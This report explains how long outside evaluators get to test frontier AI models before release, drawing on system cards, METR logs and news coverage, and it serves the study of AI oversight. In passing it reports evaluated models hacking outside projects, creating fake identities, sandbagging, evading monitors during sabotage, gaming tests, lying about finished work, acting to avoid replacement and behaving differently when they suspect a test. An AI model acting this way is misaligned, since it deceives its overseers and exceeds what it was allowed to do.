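# How long outside reviewers get to test frontier AI models before release

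## Outside review of an AI model before its release

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before releasing it, and some also give outside organisations access to it for a short time. These reviewers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing biological weapons, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or breaking into computers the model was not asked to access. The company then decides whether, when and in what form to release the model. Evaluators, companies and governments disagree over how long outside reviewers should have, and whether a law or standard should guarantee a minimum.

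A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the best. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models. The testing window is the period before release in which the evaluator can use the model. Active evaluation time is the part of that window the evaluator spends running and analysing tests, which may be much shorter than the window itself.

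### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes most of the steps in its outside review. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.

OpenAI trained Astra on large filtered datasets and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model learns to write out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. Developers save copies of a model at different points in training, called checkpoints. Outside evaluators often receive a checkpoint, which may differ from the version released to the public. For example, OpenAI tested how well Astra could control its chain of thought on request, such as by writing it in alternating upper and lower case.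 This ability grew during reinforcement learning, so an evaluator with an early checkpoint would have measured less of it.

The next step is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff start using the model for their work. OpenAI had become more careful about this step after the summer of 2026, when its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before any internal use. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI says this internal rollout came weeks before the launch. Staff are therefore already using the model by the time a review window that runs until public release closes, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if the public never gets it.

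Several outside organisations tested Astra before its launch. Apollo Research had a near-final version for three days, and for two of those days it had fast access to a checkpoint with a visible chain of thought. Gray Swan, a security company, ran 1,810 attacks against a checkpoint with safeguards switched on, to see whether instructions hidden in documents and web pages could hijack the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated cybersecurity work.

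The company then decides whether to release the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the run-up to that decision as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after it determined that the model's hacking abilities might reach "critical", a threshold in its own safety rules. Monitoring systems that read Astra's chain of thought also caught less misbehaviour than they had with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI alone decided to accept this weakness, which may have been reasonable, on the ground that Astra broke restrictions less often in the first place.

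OpenAI released the model in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. Six days after publishing the system card, the company added a passage on the limits of its alignment tests, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Abilities and tendencies

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, gave two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a series of expert-level questions on biology and biosecurity. The model scored higher than all of the human experts. OpenAI had turned off its filters for biological content for the test, because refusals would have hidden the model's knowledge. This was part of elicitation, the prompting, tools and tuning that evaluators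 use to bring out a model's full ability or its hidden behaviour. Poor elicitation can lower a model's score, so a low score is weaker evidence about its ability than a high one.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, the UK institute tested whether Astra would stay inside a hacking exercise. Its staff simulated a difficult exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. Other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra targeted outside software projects, for example by submitting malicious code to them or creating fake identities to win their maintainers' trust. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500.

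Changing the wording lowered the rate from 12% to 0.4%. A tendency varies with the situation, so a single number can't describe it, and an evaluator who tests one situation learns only about that situation.

In its own test, OpenAI chose very hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer on a server outside the assigned target, where a model could steal it. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted server in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. That result alone might have suggested that Astra keeps to its task under pressure, but outside testers at the institute used a different scenario and found conditions in which it does not. Astra often raised the possibility in its chain of thought that the environment was simulated, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, and the institute could not yet tell how far this had affected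 the model's actions.

A developer's claim that its model is not dangerously misaligned depends mostly on the model's propensity, meaning whether it is disposed to act in seriously harmful ways that its makers and users did not intend. In principle, a developcould instead base the claim on capability, by arguing that the model is too weak to do much damage. OpenAI could not argue this about Astra's hacking skills because it had rated them "critical", which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

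OpenAI's own reporting weakens another argument the developer could also make, that its monitors would catch any misbehaviour in time. When instructed to, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during acts of sabotage. OpenAI therefore treats monitoring as an extra layer and the model's underlying alignment as the main protection, for which, it writes, "there is no substitute".

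The remaining evidence is about behaviour. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in simulation, once with Astra and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic called its Claude Opus 4.6 model "well-aligned" because it had measured a low rate of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing in its August 2026 Risk Report greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Capability evaluations still matter because they show how much damage a bad tendency could do, but they cannot show that the tendency is absent.

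### The evaluators and their terms of access

Five organisations appear repeatedly in the record, including these three. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer. More recently, it has also tested whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Apollo Research looks for strategic deception and sabotage, such as a model falsifying data or concealing information its users would want. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests how models behave in simulated hacking exercises and whether they would sabotage AI safety research.

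The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses new models for the American government. It also works on tests such as the 600-question chemistry benchmark in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The title uses "CAISSI" because the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology and whether their safeguards against misuse hold.

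The private evaluators depend on the companies they examine. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of the models, and NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all concerned Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can test a closed model like Astra after its release, but they need the developer's consent to test it earlier.

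Developers can mostly refuse outside review of a model before its release. NPR found no law that requires outside evaluation, and reported that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The companies can still limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The U.S. government's own evaluator is poorly placed to fill the gap because it has no permanent director, has a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and has published nothing lately.

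Developers that grant access generally do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Influence over timing comes almost automatically, because the developer knows when a testable checkpoint will be ready and chooses the launch date, and testing has to fit between the two.

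When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. To maintain secrecy, METR (2026) also refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's output.

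Review agreements can give the developer more or less control over what reviewers publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that four companies gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. An agreement can also include an exit clause that lets the developer block adverse findings, in which case the public learns only that a review took place. Some developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside the company rather than access tied to one release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a first set of such agreements, with four firms that include METR and Apollo Research.

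### Time, a duty to answer and a veto

An evaluator that finds something alarming normally cannot stop the release. It can tell the developer and, if the contract allows, the public. A rule could give the evaluator more influence in very different ways, which debates about testing windows tend to conflate.

A minimum review period is the shortest testing window that a rule or standard allows before a developer may release or use a model. Once the period ends, the developer may go ahead whatever the evaluator has found. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a weaker, voluntary scheme in which developers can give the American government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The 30 days are a maximum, so a single day of access would fit the scheme. The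 section that sets up the scheme does not require developers to respond to what the government finds, and it expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

A duty to answer would require the developer to respond to each serious finding by fixing the problem, restricting access or explaining why it will do neither. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public and attributed to the finding. Under this demanding definition, a company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded.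 The figure therefore measures how much outsiders can verify, and may well understate how much companies fix. More days of testing would do little about the lack of public responses, since in all of these cases the evaluator had already found the problem and published it.

Some proposals address this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours making both the recommendations and the developer's replies public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would send the full report to an oversight body as well as to the company, so that someone outside the company knows what it should correct. A duty to reply need not delay a release, because it can apply to findings that arrive afterwards.

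The strongest power an outside reviewer could have is a veto, like that of drug regulators, who must approve a new medicine before its manufacturer may sell it. A regulator with a veto over AI models would need not only time and a cooperative developer but also a standard for how much risk is too much, and tests good enough to show whether a model meets it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given moment whether current evaluations are sufficient. An evaluator can report a worrying result, and a developer can respond to it, without settling that question, but a regulator with a veto would have to settle it for every model.

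## How long testers have had, according to published records

Since 2023, developers and evaluators have published how long outside testing lasted for about a dozen frontier models. Most figures fall between three days and four weeks. They are hard to compare because some cover the whole time from first access to launch, while others cover only the period when the evaluator was testing.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the fullest collection of testing times, running from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen then spot-checked and corrected it, but advises anyone who needs verified figures to go to the original sources. The compilation matches METR's log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. However, it appears to misattribute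 a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al.", since the same sentence appears word for word in a footnote to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). Figures that rest on the compilation alone, including the dates for GPT-5, therefore deserve some caution.

### Four ways to count the days

According to miclchen, METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR's testing time was therefore 22 days if counted to the preliminary results, or 28 days if counted to the release.

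The model was released 28 calendar days after METR first got access on 10 July. Counting 10 July, 20 of the days before release were weekdays, the same number of business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. These figures are maximums because they assume that METR could use the model until launch, which miclchen calls unclear from public information.

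METR said its evaluation lasted three weeks. That fits the period from 10 July to 1 August, which has 17 weekdays, counting both dates. Active evaluation time may have been shorter, since an evaluator can lose days waiting for a working checkpoint or for the developer's answers.

OpenAI received METR's preliminary results six days before the launch. The results arrived on a Friday and the launch was the following Thursday, which left three full working days. If METR had found a problem that required retraining or new safeguards, OpenAI would have had to fix it in that time or delay the launch.

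GPT-5 would have met a 20-business-day requirement if the testing period were counted from first access to release, but would have fallen three days short if the count stopped at the preliminary results.

METR had extra information as well as 28 days to test GPT-5, and it would have learned less without that information. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the evaluation a big step forward for two reasons: automated review of the model's written reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a new checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, similarly credited increased access and better evaluation science in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

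### The figures, model by model

The published durations are as follows. Where two figures exist for the same work, both appear.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Window | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to release; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Access to a February checkpoint | miclchen |
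| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months | Part of a longer programme that fell before launch | miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Period in which METR did most of the work | miclchen |
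| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or 3 weeks | Duration of the work, according to OpenAI and METR respectively | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Access | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days, or 3 weeks | First access to release, or duration of the evaluation | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | First access to release | miclchen |
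| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Time to evaluate | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks, or 10 days | Whole evaluation, or first access to preliminary report | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Duration of testing | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | Window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
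| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Unclear whether access or testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | Window | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | First checkpoint to release; actual testing was shorter | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | First to last day of the assessment | miclchen |
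| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | No start date or length in METR's report | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Access to a near-final version | OpenAI's system card for Astra |

The entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o describe an earlier practice. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, but did not say how long any of them could use the model. Its red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and the model launched on 13 May. From those dates, miclchen inferred that testing began two and a half months before launch, but individual testers may have had far less time.

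According to Google, some of the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro worked on it full-time, and others worked on it one to three days a week. For a group working one day a week, a month of access could mean as few as four days of work.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's first reasoning models, in September 2024, is the earliest in the table with exact dates for a specialist evaluator. METR received o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing both on 9 September, three days before OpenAI launched them. It had six days with o1-preview, the stronger model, including a weekend.

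METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days. METR wrote that it did most of its reported work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, but this doesn't establish how long it had access to the model. The length of access can't be inferred from the report's publication date either, because METR's list of reports dates it to 4 April 2025, well after the model's February release.

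OpenAI wrote that the work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, and METR wrote that it took three weeks. The two figures probably describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 weekdays. If OpenAI meant calendar days, the sources disagree by almost a week.

The length of access is similarly ambiguous for Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI got access on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model on Monday 29 September. That left seven calendar days, but only five weekdays, before launch. Charnock and colleagues call this "1 week" in their main text and "less than a week" in a footnote, and either can be right.

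### What happened inside a two-week evaluation

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding agent that OpenAI released in November 2025, is unusually detailed. It includes a dated log that shows how testers can lose usable time within a testing window.

METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November. The next day it gained access to a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI its questions about the model and the company's practices. It received a second checkpoint on 7 November and OpenAI's answers to the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November METR learned that the second checkpoint would be considered final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published a version on 19 November, according to its list of reports.

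METR describes a two-week evaluation, but it collected its main results in at most the last seven days. Except in passages about the early checkpoint, all the results in the report come from after the bug notice. METR had two days between that notice and the preliminary report.

METR still did a good deal of automated work in that time. It had the model attempt software tasks of varying length and used another AI model to check 385 of the runs for cheating. The checker flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them by hand. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 40 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

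METR compared its own agent software with OpenAI's but did not complete a like-for-like comparison during the assessment. It examined visible reasoning in 81 transcripts and wrote that it hoped to cover all its main tests in future. It did not assess the model's alignment. METR attributed the incomplete comparison to infrastructure problems and deliberately limited the scope of its work, so the short window does not explain every omission.

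The first eight days were of some use because METR could inspect failed runs and prepare its tests on the early checkpoint, but they count little toward the time METR spent examining the model OpenAI was about to release.

### From the findings to the release

The time developers have to act after testing ends varies as much as the testing period itself, and longer testing does not consistently go with more or less time to act. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April. That gave OpenAI two weeks after an eight-day assessment, more than twice the six days it had after METR's three weeks on GPT-5. SecureBio's schedule was better for letting findings influence a release, provided that SecureBio reported promptly.

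UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025, and the testing "lasted 8 days", according to text Anthropic published. Eight consecutive calendar days would end on 20 November, four days before the release on Monday 24 November, while eight working days would end on the day of the release. Calendar days are more likely, because Anthropic included the institute's conclusions in the system card it published at launch. That would have left Anthropic one full weekday, Friday 21 November, between the end of the testing and the launch.

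The interval is mostly unknown for the latest models. The exchanges in METR's log suggest that a developer may receive warnings during testing, so the end of testing is the latest point at which the developer could have learned of a problem from that evaluator.

Some outside reviews start only after a model is released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' or developer's work. The versions it reviewed were dated 11 February and 3 March, six and 26 days after the release. METR had access to an unredacted version, so this was a substantial outside check, but its findings could not have affected the original launch decision.

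### Where the record has gaps

miclchen included only models for which someone had published a specific or approximate duration, and warns that many others had outside evaluations of undisclosed length. The omissions can occur even within a single system card. OpenAI's description of the outside tests on GPT-5.5 contains a lot of technical detail. UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, for instance, had 32 steps, and the model completed it in one of ten attempts. Apollo Research found that the model lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. But OpenAI gives no duration for either evaluator's work, or for the work of US CAISI and the security company Irregular.

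In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also does not say when its access began or how long it lasted. Confidentiality is probably not the full explanation, because METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms, including OpenAI's review of the report, and had still published its day-by-day log. In both cases, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidential material, and METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions because of the review.

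Not knowing how long METR had to test GPT-5.6 Sol makes the results harder to interpret. METR estimated the length of task the model could complete half of the time, but the model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. It might have rewritten the tasks and run them again if it had had more days, or it might have had ample time and reached the limits of its tests, but which of these is true is unclear from its report.

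It is also unclear how long outsiders had to test several other 2026 models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders did test some of them. Anthropic cites tests by METR in its account of Mythos 5, the model it presented together with Fable 5, and reports that UK AISI tested Opus 5 in simulated computer networks. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release for months, even the date the testing window ended is debatable.

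METR's public list of evaluation reports does not fill these gaps. In late November 2026 it included a report on Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, but none on Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. METR may still have tested a model that has no listed report, as it did with Mythos 5. In 2025 METR also named Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4 among the models it had evaluated, but none of them has its own entry in the list. Some of these evaluations may have taken place after release.

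The models with known durations could have had longer or shorter testing windows than the rest, and it is hard to guess which. Developers have a reason to publicise long windows, which suggest thorough testing, while evaluators have a reason to mention short ones as a caveat to their results. Several of METR's figures appear in its reports as such caveats. Brundage and colleagues observe more generally that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation.

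### What a day of access contains

Even complete dates would not show which version of the model the evaluator tested. UK AISI spent its eight days of work on Claude Opus 4.5 testing an early snapshot. The released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot and remarked somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour and expected the institute's tests to give the same result on the final version. That reasoning is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic's own comparison of the two versions.

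A longer testing window can widen the gap between the model tested and the model released. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, leaving the evaluator with a version too different from the one the public gets. Anthropic faced the same trade-off in its own testing of Opus 4.5, because expert red-teaming and trials with human participants took longer than automated tests. It ran these slower tests on an earlier snapshot without the usual safety training, and used automated scores to check that the snapshot was as capable as the released model.

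Charnock and colleagues assume a constant number of staff in their analysis, so more days mean more hours of expert work. In practice, staffing varies widely between evaluators. For GPT-5, Microsoft's AI Red Team had more than 70 experts attack several checkpoints over several weeks. Even one day of work from each would add up to 14 working weeks for one person. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen notes, so its testing is not independent in the way METR's is. The Microsoft entry is the only one in the compilation that includes a headcount.

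The testers' tasks also differ. SecureBio can put a prepared set of biology questions to a new model quickly. To test Opus 4.5, UK AISI built realistic scenarios in which the model could sabotage safety research, and it covered only a limited set. Eight days could be plenty of time for the questions but barely enough for the scenarios, so the identical figures for SecureBio and UK AISI in the table are little evidence of how thorough either assessment was.

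Computing power can limit testing as much as time does. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills, it allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt on its simulated networks, and OpenAI reports that the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A longer testing period with the same token limit would not have shown UK AISI how well GPT-5.5 could do with more tokens. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only a modest benefit beyond five million.

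### Are the windows getting shorter?

The seven months recorded for GPT-4 and the three days for GPT-6 Astra measure different things, so charting them together would misleadingly suggest a collapse in testing time. The GPT-4 figure starts with the recruitment of testers, while the Astra figure covers one evaluator's access to a nearly finished model. METR's list of reports also has nothing between March 2023 and August 2024, so specialist evaluators hardly had generous access in the early period.

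It is fairer to compare testing times for one evaluator at a time. METR's published figures for OpenAI models rose up to August 2025, from six days for o1-preview and seven for GPT-4.5 to 15 days or three weeks for o3, and three weeks within a four-week window for GPT-5. They then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR regarded that model as an incremental improvement on GPT-5 and could reuse much of its earlier reasoning, so the shorter evaluation was not necessarily worse. Charnock and colleagues also noted longer time frames in some recent evaluations, but found that outside evaluators generally still received "days rather than weeks".

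UK AISI's figures for Anthropic's models give some support to the opposite view. The institute had at most five weekdays before the launch of Sonnet 4.5, probably six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. The drop between the two Opus models is sharp, and Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch and declined to give a formal assessment. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and UK AISI may have been able to reuse its tests. US CAISI had one week for each Opus model.

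The published durations for 2026 look short as a group. Every one in the table is eight days or less, except the upper limit for Apollo's work on Opus 4.6, whereas METR alone had more than eight days three times in 2025. Part of this apparent drop comes from who reported durations. METR supplied all the long windows in 2025, but its GPT-5.6 Sol report gives no duration.

The evidence is therefore too limited to establish a general trend towards shorter testing periods. It does show that a specialist evaluator often had about a week, in both early 2025 and early 2026, and that the four weeks for GPT-5 were exceptional. Among recent models, miclchen found none with a documented access period longer than GPT-5's.

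## What testers and developers have said about the time

Published dates show how long outside testing lasted, but the main evidence on whether that was enough time comes from the testers and developers themselves. Some of their statements appear in evaluation reports under an organisation's name, and others come from interviews with journalists, often given anonymously.

### METR's caveats about capability tests

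METR cited how long some of its tests took as a caveat to its results. For example, miclchen quotes METR as saying that its work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini took "only three weeks".

METR thought a lack of time had limited its testing of o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR tested the model in "a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that o3 could score higher on its benchmarks with more effort to elicit its capabilities.

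Because this complaint is about a capability test, the error is mostly toward underestimating the model, and readers can treat METR's result for o3 as a rough minimum. But a developer that relies on a score that is too low might release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

METR wrote in the same report that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks, and that it was working on better evaluation processes.

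Some coverage overstated METR's complaint. All Global News' version of the story, *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, carries a clarification, dated 27 April, that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. By the published dates, METR had much longer with o3 than with o1-preview, which fits the clarification.

Despite limited time, METR found that o3 had a "high propensity" to get around tests in sophisticated ways to raise its score, even when this clearly went against the user's intentions, according to Tech Twisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. Apollo Research also documented deceptive behaviour in o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI said the mismatches between what the models said and did were generally harmless, but that users should know about them. A short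 evaluation can reveal behaviour that a model shows often, but failing to find a behaviour is much weaker evidence that it is absent.

Government testers have been less specific about time. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. In their report, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, they wrote that they tested it "during a limited period".

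### Preliminary findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers have sometimes acknowledged the time pressure on outside testers. In its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), Anthropic thanked them for sharing results, "often with a very rapid turnaround", and said that UK AISI and Apollo had sent summaries of their initial findings "on fairly short notice". Anthropic offered these remarks as thanks rather than as an admission that the testing had been too short. It found the testers' results generally consistent with its own.

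Both organisations tested the model's propensities and called their findings early or preliminary. UK AISI put the model in scenarios where it learned that it would be replaced. Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. However, 16.6% of the time it said without prompting that it was in an evaluation, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1.

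The institute had only begun to validate these results, by varying key features of the scenarios, and was still working to make the scenarios more realistic and rigorous. It warned that the absolute numbers did not indicate how often the model would behave this way in normal use.

UK AISI probably got this far in a few days because it built its tests on an evaluation tool that Anthropic had shared before making it public, and on a scenario from Anthropic's earlier research. But borrowing from a developer also makes the outside test less independent of the developer's own tests.

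In Apollo's evaluations, Sonnet 4.5 showed no strategic deception, while other models had rates of up to 12%. But Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being evaluated 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, it was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this effect partly explained the low deception rate.

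METR had a good idea whether its o3 score was too high or too low. Apollo did not know in which direction its Sonnet 4.5 results might be wrong, because it could not tell whether the model was honest in general or mainly when it suspected a test. Repeating the same tests for another week would not have settled this.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this evaluation awareness, Apollo gave no formal assessment.

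Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without "substantial further experiments". It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to provide a formal assessment "at this stage". Anthropic published this explanation in the model's system card, in a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. They warned readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic added that it was still interested in outside testing, by Apollo and others, and in working with partners on evaluation awareness.

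Neither organisation described the further experiments or estimated how long they would take. Apollo's earlier work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the experiments would have had to either use scenarios the model doesn't recognise as tests or measure how much recognising them changes its behaviour.

Evaluation awareness and lack of time both contributed to Apollo's decision. Awareness made the existing tests uninformative, so another month of running them would not have resolved Apollo's doubt. Apollo needed more time to develop better tests. It might have succeeded with several more months, although it did not claim that the new experiments would have worked.

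*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the outcome to evaluation awareness alone and objects that Anthropic buried it as "a procedural footnote". The essay leaves out the part of Apollo's explanation that concerns time. The joint summary contains no complaint that Anthropic refused to extend the testing, so it would also be wrong to cite the episode as a simple case of a developer allowing too few days. Apollo's wording could mean either that it ran out of time before the launch or that it judged the work would take too much of its staff's time.

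UK AISI did report findings on Opus 4.6, after three working days. It found no instances of the model sabotaging AI safety research. The model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, down from 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. The institute listed evaluation awareness as a limitation but still reported the results.

UK AISI's figures on evaluation awareness seem to conflict with Apollo's findings. In the institute's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two older models. Different scenarios could explain this, and Apollo published no percentage to compare. The low figure is not very reassuring, because when the institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor. Anthropic concluded that the model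 was good at recognising tests but not consistently open about it.

UK AISI also warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was highly confident it would not be caught. More runs of the same tests would help detect rare sabotage, but would do little to detect a model that avoids sabotage whenever it might be caught.

Apollo's decision may therefore partly reflect its standard for publishing results. It had published hedged findings on Sonnet 4.5 after less than a week, despite the model's strong evaluation awareness. It may have seen a worse problem in Opus 4.6, or become less willing to publish findings that readers could mistake for reassurance.

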